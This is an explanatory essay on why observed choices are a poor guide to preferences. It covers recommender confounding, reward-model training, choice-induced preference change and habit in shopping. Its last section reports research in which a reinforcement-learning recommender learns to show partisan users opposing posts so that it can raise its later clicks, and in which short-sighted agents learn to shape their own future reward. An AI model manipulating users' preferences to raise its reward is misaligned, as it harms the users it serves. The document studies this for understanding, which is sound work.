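A learner that treats every click as a sign of liking estimates that 59% of users like the promoted video, almost twice the true share. It also estimates that promotion led 43 more users in every hundred to like the video, when the true number is 10. Promotion makes every user 40 percentage points more likely to click, whether or not they like the video, which accounts for 40 of the 43 extra clicks. The other three come from the ten additional users who like the video, since users who like it are 30 points more likely to click than those who don't.

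This mistake can reverse a ranking. Suppose half of all users like a rival video that the app has never promoted. If the table's click rates for users who like a video and users who don't also apply to this one, 25% of users click on it, and the learner ranks it far below the promoted video.

*Conditioning* on promotion, which means comparing only videos that had the same promotion, corrects the ranking. Without promotion, the rival gets 25% and the first video 16%. If the app promotes both, and half of users still like the rival, the rival gets 65% and the first video 59%.

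Conditioning does not show how many people like either video, or whether promotion changed their minds. The learner has two click rates, 16% without promotion and 59% with it, but six unknowns: the share of users who like the video with and without promotion, and the click rates of likers and other users in each case. Each row below produces the same two overall click rates. In all of them, 20% of users like the video before promotion, likers click 40% of the time without promotion and 80% with it, and other users click 10% of the time without it.

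| Effect of promotion on liking | Users who like it when promoted | Others who click when promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Wins people over | 30% | 50% |
| None | 20% | 54% |
| Puts people off | 10% | 57% |

A survey could separate these rows if the same users answered it accurately. Even then, the app's designers would have to decide whether to serve the tastes users had before the promotion or after it, because the ten in every hundred whom it won over really do like the video now.

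Conditioning on what the app is doing now is not always enough either. In the experiment on X, users who switched from the algorithmic feed back to the chronological one showed no measurable change in political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to, although the researchers cannot rule out that the two groups of users differed from the start. If their explanation is right, two people with the same settings today may want different things because of the feeds they had last year.

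### Influences that look alike in the data

Promotion could instead have changed behaviour but not preferences. If liking had stayed at 20% and the other figures were unchanged, 56% of users would have clicked instead of 59%. The learner would then only need to find out how much promotion adds to clicks and subtract it, because there would be one set of preferences to recover.

When a person's options are restricted, an observer needs to know what they were choosing from, which can be hard to establish. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) points out that a missing click may mean that a user was not interested or that the app never showed them the item. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy design caught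 their eye, without noticing a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes with a robot that learned from routes demonstrated on a grid. With the median mistake, the robot still chose equally good routes. The robot did worst when it and the person each considered routes that the other did not, and only the robot considered the best route. It then took the person's failure to choose that route as evidence against it, and in extreme cases inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

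Recommender researchers often correct for unequal exposure with *inverse propensity weighting*, the method behind *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026). The system estimates the probability that a user saw an item and divides the weight of each click by it, so each click on a video that reached one user in ten counts ten times. The method can't correct for a video that reached nobody, because there are no clicks to weight. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025), which also corrects for exposure, explicitly assumes that what a system shows people does not affect their underlying preferences. This assumption fails when promoting a video changes how much users like it.

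Some influences fit more than one category. Defaults look most like causes of behaviour alone. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports that they change behaviour by an average of 0.58 standard deviations across 14 results, with a wide margin of error (0.17 to 1.00), and classes them among the nudges that work through effort. If so, a viewer who lets autoplay run may care little for the next clip and not bother to stop it. But an effect on behaviour cannot show that liking stayed the same. For a viewer who has never found the autoplay setting, the default also works as a restriction.

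Exposure can change liking as well as behaviour. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015), people smelled the same odours in several sessions, and their ratings rose for neutral and mildly pleasant odours but not for unpleasant or very pleasant ones. Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In *BRAND*, a database of brand ratings, familiarity and liking correlate at 0.73. Familiarity may increase liking, but people also seek out brands they like, and a product's quality may increase both.

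Social norms may be a common cause, leading people both to follow the crowd and to share its tastes, but trials of messages about norms give little support to this. One message told doctors that 80% of practices had cut or stabilised their antibiotic prescribing, while theirs had not. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) pooled 89 studies of health behaviour with 85,759 participants. The average effect was 0.1 standard deviations, and it disappeared after a correction for publication bias. However, few of the studies checked whether the messages had even changed what people thought was normal, and a message is a weak test of norms that people have lived with since childhood.

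When people adapt to poor options, the restriction limits what they can do and also changes what they want. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to model *adaptive preferences*, which form when people unknowingly adjust what they want to what they can get. If someone lowers the vine, a fox that only lacked access will eat the grapes, whereas one whose preferences have adapted will leave them. An observer who records all the second fox's options will therefore still conclude that it never cared for grapes, and would get the same answer by asking it.

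In the fable, the fox that calls the grapes sour may have a mistaken belief about them rather than a new taste, and a single bite would correct that belief. When someone who grew up without access to music lessons now has no interest in them, it may be harder to test whether the cause is a mistaken belief or a change in taste.

### Confounding in the training of language models

Common causes also affect data that developers collect by asking people to choose. Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. The usual behavioural model of these choices is the softmax rule with two options and σ = 1.

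Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a problem of causal inference. The prompt and the two responses are like a treatment in a medical trial, and the person's choice is the outcome. Developers want to know what people would choose if they saw other texts, but they observe only choices between texts that people did see. Three assumptions together make the observed choices a sound guide:

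1. *Consistency*: the recorded choice is the one that the person would make if given those texts.
2. *Unconfoundedness*: nothing unobserved affects both which texts a person sees and which they prefer.
3. *Positivity*: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Even then, as with any softmax model, the data reveal only differences in reward. The third assumption is hopeless for language, because most possible texts never appear. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two others:

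4. *Latent sufficiency*: rewards depend on the texts only through a limited set of features, such as truthfulness or length.
5. *Latent positivity*: every combination of those features has some chance of appearing.

In one of their experiments, making some combinations of features rare in training reduced accuracy mainly on choices where the features pulled in opposite directions. They gave each response a reward made up of one quarter truthfulness and three quarters obedience to instructions, and trained models on the resulting choices. When the two features were uncorrelated in training, the model correctly predicted 69.3% of new choices of the same kind and 64.5% in a test where the features pulled in opposite directions. With a training correlation of 0.9, accuracy fell to 67.6% and 57.8% respectively. Random guessing would get 50%. In the original dataset, the correlation is 0.63.

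Unconfoundedness fails when the people who write the prompts also judge the responses. Medical experts, for example, ask about specialised topics, receive detailed answers full of jargon, and tend to like them. Their expertise affects both what they see and what they prefer. A reward model trained without information about who is an expert may predict that everyone wants jargon on these topics. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) had already applied causal methods to readers' responses in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes an attempt to stop reward models from relying on irrelevant features such as length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar focus on users' own objectives.

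Their main experiment uses a public dataset in which labellers judged responses to requests for assistance for helpfulness, and responses to prompts meant to provoke harmful output for harmlessness. Other researchers had added artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as the response to a harmful prompt that someone who cares only about helpfulness would choose. These labels let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the type of prompt matched the labeller's objective, from 50% (no confounding) to 100% (the original data).

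They compared three models, all of which were given each labeller's objective. The simplest fed the objective and the text into one network. A "multihead" model first summarised the text and then used a separate predictor for each objective. An "adversarial" model added a component that predicted the objective from the summary, and was trained to produce summaries that made this prediction fail. This was meant to discard clues about the type of prompt that only coincided with a preference. The table gives the percentage of choices in new examples that each model predicted correctly.

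| Matching prompts in training | Simple, mismatched test | Multihead, mismatched test | Adversarial, mismatched test | Adversarial, matched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 66.3 |
| 80% | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 68.4 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 68.4 |

The adversarial design helped as long as the training data contained some mismatched examples. When it contained none, the adversarial model did slightly worse than the simple model, and all three models were close to guessing. A developer who tested only on matched examples would not have noticed the problem, because the adversarial model's score on those examples was then at its highest.

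The models in the experiment were given users' objectives, which developers rarely have for real users. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, or inferring their objectives from their background and past behaviour. They also note that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and that data from several environments may allow weaker assumptions.

### Randomising what people see

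Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random assignment the gold standard, and an app can randomise much more easily than a hospital can. Suppose that, out of every hundred users, the app promotes the video to the 20 who already like it and to 20 of the 80 who do not. As before, promotion wins over one in eight of the non-likers it reaches. Then 67% of the users who see the promotion click, compared with 10% of the rest, a gap of 57 points. If the app instead picks users at random, the gap returns to 43 points, the true effect of promotion on clicks.

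Randomising promotion removes every arrow that leads into it, including those from causes that nobody has thought to measure. The arrows from promotion to liking and to clicking remain. Of the 43 points, 40 still have nothing to do with liking, and the three explanations of the click record fit a perfect randomised trial equally well. Gauthier and colleagues could say that X's algorithm had changed people's priorities because they asked about those priorities in a survey, which showed what the rise in engagement would not have shown.

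Inferring preferences from clicks in a randomised trial requires an additional assumption. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, studied this problem on Twitter (now X). They treated whether a user values a post as a hidden variable and linked it to behaviour by assuming that people almost never value a post on which they click "See less often". They then compared random recommendations with algorithmic ones, supplied their own estimates of how much valuable content each contained, and assumed that people who value a post behave the same way in both. The resulting model treated a retweet as better evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as better evidence than a click.

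Milli and colleagues warn that the assumption about behaviour can fail, because an algorithm built to attract clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value. The failure would be obvious with the promoted video, because a learner that applied the unpromoted click rates of 40% and 10% to the promoted group would calculate that 163% of users like it. If a gentler promotion made everyone only 5 percentage points more likely to click, 24% of users would click, and the learner would estimate that 47% like the video. That estimate is believable, but the true figure is 30%.

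Random assignment has a similar limit when developers use it to decide which language model prompts people see. Experts and beginners then judge the same texts, so expertise no longer determines what people see. It still affects what they prefer, so an average over both groups may suit neither. People also judge answers to questions they would never have asked, and may care less about those answers or understand them less well.

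Developers can lose the benefit of randomising by how they use the data. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that common practices can introduce confounding by causing a system to ignore features it had observed. Their examples include A/B testing, in which a company gives different users different versions of its product. If half the users saw a version that promoted the video and the training data do not record which half, the learner will again treat the gap between 59% and 16% as a difference in taste.

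An app also can't randomise some common causes. It can randomise a feed for seven weeks, but not the incomes, schools and languages its users grew up with. If some users have adapted to having few options, random assignment will put about equal numbers of them in each group, and their clicks in both groups will reflect those adapted preferences.

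## How acting changes what people prefer

When an app assigns clips at random, its designers know why a viewer saw a clip, but the viewer's tastes can still change while they watch. If watching the clip makes them like it more, the preference the designers set out to measure will have changed by the next evening.

The third premise of the case against observation is that what people do shapes what they want as well as showing it, as Ariely and Norton (2008) argue in *How actions create – not just reveal – preferences*. Researchers took decades to disentangle the evidence for this, because what a person already liked affects both their choice and their later rating.

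### Why people might come to like what they have done

The oldest explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, a theory the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. People feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their attitudes, and they can ease it by changing the attitude. Ariely and Norton describe a classic experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith in which people did a boring task and then told someone else it was enjoyable. Those who were paid a little for this lie liked the task more afterwards than those who were paid a lot. The large payment was a good enough excuse for lying, while people who had lied for very little could feel better by deciding that the task had been fun.

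Daryl Bem's *self-perception* theory, which does not depend on discomfort, holds that people infer their own preferences from their past behaviour, much as they would infer a stranger's. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo, infers that she likes it and buys it again. She has forgotten that she was in a rush that day, or that the shampoo was on offer.

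Ariely and Norton call a chain of such inferences "self-herding". In the experiment where social security numbers affected what people would pay, participants' later bids for wine were consistent with their first, and they bid more for better bottles. Someone who saw only the later bids would see orderly preferences and could not tell that they started from an arbitrary number. Alós-Ferrer and Granic cite later studies that cast doubt on such effects.

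Habit is a simpler possible explanation. Doing something once may make people more likely to do it again, whether or not they draw any conclusion about themselves.

These accounts do not establish what has changed. Ariely and Norton ask whether someone who once paid more for a wine now enjoys it more, or only overestimates how much they enjoy it. They cite brain scans of people drinking wine labelled with different prices. Activity changed with the price in regions linked to reward and memory, but not in taste regions. The person may buy the wine again in either case, so we cannot tell from their purchases which is true.

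### Rate, choose, rate again

The standard test dates from 1956, when the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the *free-choice experiment*. Participants rate or rank a set of items, such as posters. Each then chooses between two items that they rated about equally, and finally rates the whole set again. Researchers look for *spreading*, a growing gap between the chosen item and the rejected one:

spreading = (chosen − rejected, second rating) − (chosen − rejected, first rating)

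For half a century, experiments repeatedly found positive spreading. Psychologists reported it, or something like it, in amnesia patients, four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. They usually attributed it to dissonance. In this explanation, people adjust how much they like each item to feel better about rejecting one with some good points and choosing one with some bad points.

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the same result can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose everyone rates poster A one point above poster B, but these ratings are imprecise. Half of the participants truly favour A by 3 points, and the other half favour B by 1. Participants then choose and re-rate the posters according to their true preferences.

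| | Truly favour A by 3 | Truly favour B by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, A minus B | +1 | +1 |
| Choice | A | B |
| Second rating, A minus B | +3 | −1 |
| Spreading | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |

On average, the chosen poster's rating rises by 2 points relative to the rejected one's, although every participant likes both posters exactly as much as before. This happens because the choice sorts people by a preference that the first rating measured badly, and that preference then shows up in the second rating.

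Brehm's comparison with a control group does not remove the problem. Researchers measure how much A gains on B, and in the choice group they leave out anyone who chose B, the poster with the lower first rating. They cannot leave out the people in the control group who would have chosen B, because that group rates the posters twice without choosing between them. In the example, A gains 2 points among the people who remain in the choice group. In the control group, it gains 2 points with half the people and loses 2 with the other half, for an average of zero, so the comparison shows a 2-point effect of choosing that does not exist.

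An experiment by Egan and colleagues shows the same mistake in another form. Four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers they had seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third one. They picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, compared with 53% among children who had not made the first choice. Egan and colleagues expected 50% if preferences had not changed. But a child who picks sticker A over sticker B probably ranks the three stickers ABC, ACB or CAB. C ranks above B in two of these, so a child with stable preferences would pick B about a third of the time.

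The artefact can even reproduce the finer predictions of dissonance theory. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated 10,000 experiments with artificial participants whose preferences never changed. Difficult choices produced clear spreading and easy ones almost none, as the theory predicts. An easy choice adds little information to the first rating. The artefact could also explain why amnesia patients showed spreading after choices they could not remember.

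### Choosing before or after the second ranking

Chen and Risen tested their argument by varying when students made a choice. The students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth the first time. Half of them chose before the second ranking, as in Brehm's design. The others chose after it, so their choice could not have caused any change between the two rankings.

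| | Spreading, choice before second ranking | Spreading, choice after second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (40 students per group) | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
| Experiment 2 (50 students per group) | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |

In both experiments, the print that students later chose had moved up relative to the other one before they chose it. The difference between the groups in the first experiment was well within what chance could produce. A traditional analysis of the same data, leaving out students who chose the ninth print, would have shown a statistically significant effect.

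Students in the first experiment made twelve choices but expected to receive only one of the prints they chose, so they may have had little to justify. In the second, they expected to receive the print they chose and knew they would not get the other. This time, choosing before the second ranking increased the spreading by a full place, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). About half of the measured spreading was still present without any prior choice.

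Chen and Risen also offered a proof that stable preferences must produce positive spreading. It assumes that ratings are unbiased but imprecise, and that preferences partly guide choices. Let D be A's first rating minus B's. The proof takes the average difference in the second ratings to be D as well. People who choose A like it more, relative to B, than people who choose B do. The second difference will therefore average above D for the first group and below D for the second, so both groups show positive spreading.

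Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that the step about the average second gap does not always hold. In their counterexample, one option's true value is 1, 2 or 3, the other's is 2, 3 or 4, and a rating can miss the true value by at most one point. Someone who rates the options 0 and 5 must therefore value them at 1 and 4, so their second ratings will be 3 points apart on average, not 5. If they choose the option they prefer, spreading will average −2. Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved that stable preferences always produce positive spreading when the two options' first ratings are equal, but with larger gaps spreading can be positive or negative.

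They agree that the free-choice design is flawed, but they are more hopeful about the older studies. They argue that if stable preferences can produce negative spreading, decades of positive results probably reflect a real effect, unless negative results went unpublished. This argument is not strong, because most of the experiments used closely rated pairs, for which the artefact tends to be positive. The false step was also very nearly true in Chen and Risen's data. Among students who had not yet chosen, the average gap between the seventh and ninth prints changed by only about 0.1 places in the first experiment and 0.02 in the second.

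### Making people believe they chose

A better test separates the choice from the preference behind it. Sharot and colleagues did this with *blind choice*. They told participants that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to read, and asked them to choose one. In fact, only strings of nonsense letters appeared, for two milliseconds. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen. When a computer made the choice for them, their ratings did not change. Critics have objected that guessing between invisible options barely counts as choosing.

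Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, used a card trick instead. They showed 40 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed the participant a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those six, the experimenter had secretly swapped in the face that the participant had turned down.

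Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps, even counting cases where they said only at the end that something had seemed odd. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*, and they have also produced it with jam, tea and political opinions.

Later in the session, participants chose from the same pairs again, this time without any swaps. They repeated their original choice 93% of the time if there had been no swap the first time, 57% if there had been one, and 44% if they had missed it. People who missed a swap may have cared less about the two faces to begin with, so the 57% figure, which includes all swaps, is safer. In a final round, participants rated each face separately on a ten-point scale. They rated the originally chosen face 1.2 points higher than the rejected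 one when there had been no swap and 0.2 points higher when there had been one, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations. The statistical tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat 240 trials from 40 people as independent.

Participants had also spent longer looking at the swapped face, and exposure alone can increase liking. In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues therefore gave some participants the rejected face to look at for ten seconds without pretending they had chosen it. These participants stuck to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with about 62% for participants who had been given a swapped face.

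Believing that one has chosen something therefore seems to be enough to change later choices. Johansson and colleagues could not separate the effect of this belief from the effect of explaining the supposed choice aloud. They think self-perception fits better than dissonance, partly because in a related study of theirs, people's pupils, which widen with surprise or mental effort, did not widen when people missed a swap.

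### A test with money at stake

People can easily feel unsure about faces and holiday destinations, and the choices in these experiments had no real consequences. Alós-Ferrer and Granic wanted to know whether choosing also changes preferences when the options are clear and the rewards real. If it does, any method that infers preferences from choices will change the preferences it measures.

The experimenters used lotteries and did not deceive anyone. One target lottery, for example, paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. Participants first chose between the target and another lottery that was plainly better or plainly worse, for instance with a top prize 20p higher or lower. The experimenters decided at random whether it was better or worse. Since nearly everyone takes the better lottery, the experimenters could control whether a participant chose or rejected the target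 without learning anything about the participant's tastes. The participant then chose between the target and a third lottery that paid £3.70 with a probability of 38% and £1.70 otherwise. Each participant made sixteen choices, two for each of eight targets, and one of those choices determined how much they were paid.

The experimenters registered their plan in advance and analysed the choices of 586 people. In eight later decisions, people who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 for those who had earlier rejected them and 6.06 for a separate group that had not seen them before. There was no significant effect even in the four harder decisions, where a slight shift in liking could have changed the choice.

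This is good evidence that a trivial choice between clearly described gambles does not change preferences. It is weaker evidence about choices that involve a sacrifice, as Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge. Nobody needs to justify taking more money over less, so dissonance theory would predict little change here. Self-perception may also matter less when the odds and prizes are on the screen, because people can judge the lottery directly instead of inferring their preferences from their past behaviour.

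### How large the effect is

Izuma and Murayama pooled the first four studies that corrected for the artefact and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.42), less than half the 0.61 that an earlier meta-analysis had reported. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an average of 0.40 (interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no evidence that publication bias explained the result.

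In Chen and Risen's second experiment, the difference of one place was about 0.38 standard deviations. An effect of average size would therefore move a chosen print up roughly one place relative to the rejected print in a list of fifteen. That could easily reverse the order of two prints that someone likes about equally, but it would not make a favourite of the print ranked fourteenth.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated a related experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories, in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Some participants wrote an essay against their own view after a reminder that they were free to refuse, while others were simply told to write one. Dissonance theory predicts more attitude change in people who felt free, because they cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote. The study found no significant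 difference between these two groups, but writing against one's own view did change attitudes compared with writing on a neutral topic.

That result counts more against dissonance as the explanation than against the premise that acting changes preferences, because people's attitudes changed after they acted whether or not they felt they had a choice. However, composing an argument also gives people new reasons to believe its conclusion, so the change may not have come from the act itself.

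There is much less evidence on how long such changes last, because most of these experiments measured them within a single session. Sharot and colleagues asked participants to rate holiday destinations again three years after choosing, and reported that some of the change remained. Izuma and Murayama doubt this because participants made the control choices three years after the first ratings, so those choices may have reflected their original preferences less closely. They also point out that the study did not report a significant difference between the choice and control conditions after three years.

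### Habit or taste in the shopping basket

Economists face the same puzzle in records of everyday purchases. Shoppers tend to buy the brand they bought last time. Buying it may have made them more likely to want it again, which economists call *state dependence*, or households may simply have different lasting tastes, which they call *heterogeneity*. James Heckman set out the distinction in 1981 and warned that heterogeneity can look like state dependence.

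Suppose a shop sells two brands of margarine. Each week, half of its customers buy each brand, and 68% buy the same brand as the week before. One explanation is that half of the customers buy brand A on 80% of their trips and the other half on 20%, regardless of what they bought last. The chance of a repeat is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Another explanation is that all customers have the same tastes, and each repeats their last purchase 68% of the time out of habit.

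A two-week record is too short to separate these explanations, but researchers can separate them with a longer record or with a promotion so generous that every household buys brand A for a week.

| Share of households that buy A | Lasting tastes | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| After buying A twice in a row | 76% | 68% |
| After buying B, then A | 50% | 68% |
| One week after the promotion | 50% | 68% |
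| Two weeks after the promotion | 50% | 56% |

If households have lasting tastes, the promotion has no effect once it ends, but if they form habits, its effect fades over several weeks. Real households probably have both, and an economist whose model allows for too few kinds of taste will mistake the remaining differences between households for habit. Tastes can also be temporary, as when someone on a month-long diet keeps buying the low-fat brand. A temporary price cut also helps distinguish these tastes from habit, provided its timing is unrelated to who is on a diet.

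In *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) tested for state dependence, meaning that buying a brand makes a household more likely to buy it again, in purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. The tendency to repeat remained when they allowed tastes to vary flexibly between households, and temporary changes in taste that lasted for several purchases did not explain it.

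State dependence can arise without a change in preferences. Shoppers may stay with a brand because comparing the others takes effort, or because they know what it tastes like and don't know about the rest. Dubé and colleagues tested these explanations against *loyalty*, in which buying or consuming a product makes people like it more. Their data were consistent with loyalty but not with search or learning. This is some of the best evidence for the third premise from outside the laboratory, although it covers only two kinds of product. The effects of choosing and consuming are also hard to separate, because people who buy orange juice also drink it.

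The size of the effect is also hard to estimate, because records usually begin after habits have started to form. A household's first recorded purchase depends on earlier, unrecorded ones. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020) found that the usual shortcuts for dealing with this can misstate the strength of state dependence (the effect of past purchases on current ones) by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even with fairly long records. Their method estimates the missing history along with everything else. It assumes that prices and purchases had settled into a stable pattern before the record began, which is more plausible for an established product like margarine than for a new app.

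### What a long record then shows

An observer who applies inverse reinforcement learning to such a record and assumes fixed preferences will count the effects of past choices as part of what the person wants. If a household with no lasting taste buys the same brand again 68% of the time, the softmax rule with σ = 1 implies that the last brand it bought is worth about 0.75 more to it. A second household with the same habit and a lasting preference for brand A, worth 0.5, would buy A 78% of the time after buying A and 44% of the time after buying B. Over the years, A's share of its purchases would settle at 66%.

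The observer who ignores habit takes the logarithm of 66 ÷ 34 and infers a preference of about 0.68, which is over a third too high. An observer who knows that the last purchase matters can do better by looking separately at weeks that follow A and weeks that follow B. The logarithm of the odds of buying A is 1.25 after A and −0.25 after B. Their average is the lasting preference, 0.5, and half their difference is the effect of habit, 0.75.

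That calculation works because the habit depends only on the last purchase. If the effects of choices build up, early choices made by chance can shape the whole record. Suppose viewers start out equally fond of two series, and their chance of picking each one is proportional to one plus the number of times they have already watched it. The first pick is equally likely to be either series, but the chance of picking the same one again is two-thirds, and it changes with each later pick. In the long run, the share of a viewer's picks that goes to either series is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Half of these viewers will end up watching one series at least three-quarters of the time, although none of them preferred it at the start.

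By then they may really prefer it. An observer can use the record as it stands to predict what they will watch tomorrow, but not to work out what they would have liked if the first coin had landed the other way. The experiments with prints and faces covered only one or a few choices per person, rather than years of them, so they do not show whether real choices build up like this.

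## Learning systems that change the preferences they measure

In that example, chance determined which series each viewer came to favour. On a real video app, a recommender influences a viewer's first pick and every later one, and developers then train the recommender on those picks. The fourth premise of the case against observation is that such a system causes some of the change in the preferences it is supposed to learn.

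### Why a recommender's predictions improve

Suppose an app offers each viewer a comedy and a drama every evening and predicts which one they will watch. In its first month it is right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. A year later it is right 80% of the time. At least three things could have happened:

- *The app learned.* Half the viewers had always picked the comedy on 80% of evenings, and the other half had always picked the drama on 80%. The app found out who was who.
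- *The viewers changed by themselves.* Everyone picked at random at first. During the year, half of them took to comedy and half to drama, for reasons unconnected with the app.
- *The app changed the viewers.* Everyone picked at random at first. The app kept putting comedies at the top of the screen for some viewers and dramas for others, until each group picked its usual fare on 80% of evenings.

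The prediction record is the same in all three cases, but we can learn more from a record of individual choices. As with the margarine buyers, someone who picks one kind of programme 80% of the time has a 68% chance of choosing the same kind on two given evenings, compared with 50% for someone who picks at random.

| Chance that two picks by one viewer match | First month | A year later | A year later, if the app had set the order at random |
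|---|---|---|---|
| The app learned | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| The viewers changed by themselves | 50% | 68% | 68% |
| The app changed the viewers | 50% | 68% | 50% |

If the app only learned its viewers' preferences without changing them, their choices were already consistent in the first month. To find out whether the app caused a change, its developers need a record of choices made before it began recommending programmes and a comparison group, such as viewers who saw the programmes in random order. An app that has made recommendations since its first day may have neither.

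Accuracy can also rise because the mix of users changes. If half the users are 90% predictable and the other half 60%, average accuracy is 75%. If everyone in the less predictable half leaves, it rises to 90%, although nobody's tastes have changed and the app has learned nothing. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term in its title for any change a system's behaviour causes in its own data, whether by altering people's interests or by driving some of them away. The paper does not consider such shifts bad in themselves. A collision alarm that works well also changes its own data, because drivers who hear it crash less often. The problem in news recommendation is that the designers wanted accurate predictions about their existing users, but rewarded accuracy however the system achieved it.

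### How the incentive arises

A system can change people by accident, but it has an incentive to change them if doing so would raise its reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define this incentive using causal graphs with one point for the system's decision and another for its reward. They prove that a graph allows an incentive to control users' opinions exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the opinions, to the reward. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that such a path exists only if the content the system shows influences users' opinions and those opinions influence the clicks that count as reward.

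Suppose a user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, and each right-wing post they see multiplies their later click rate on left-wing posts by 1.1. Showing one right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks now but adds 0.04 for each left-wing post that follows, so it increases total clicks if at least eight follow. A system rewarded only for the next click gains nothing from this. Over 30 recommendations, however, showing only left-wing posts yields 12 expected clicks, while showing seven right-wing posts and then 23 left-wing ones yields about 18, if the click rate is capped at 75%.

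Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard algorithm would discover this strategy. They simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a recommender that showed each user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action. Its only data were how many posts from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked.

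With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they clicked on. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half mainly left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom no post could polarise, it recommended what they liked. The same phases appeared with partisan users it had not been trained on.

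Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. By their definition, a recommender exploits tampering if it would have learned to recommend something different in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers can simulate such a world and train a recommender in it, but a company can't do so with its real users.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned a similar number of clicks, so avoiding the polarising strategy would have meant losing few clicks. Yet the Q-learning recommender learned that strategy each time they retrained it. They had programmed the polarising effect themselves, in simplified form, based on research into social media. Their experiment therefore shows that a common algorithm will find and use such effects where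 they exist, but not how often they occur in real users.

Rewarding a system only for the next click may not stop it from learning to influence later ones. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. A program that always cooperates averages 0 per round and one that never does averages −0.5, but a program that ignores the future should never cooperate. Ordinary short-sighted programs behaved as expected. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored well because of their own earlier cooperation, so they multiplied. Even without population-based training, a Q-learning program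 set to ignore the future kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

A system designed to pursue only immediate reward can still end up sacrificing reward now for reward later. Selecting the best of several versions may be enough to cause this, even if the stated goal stays the same.

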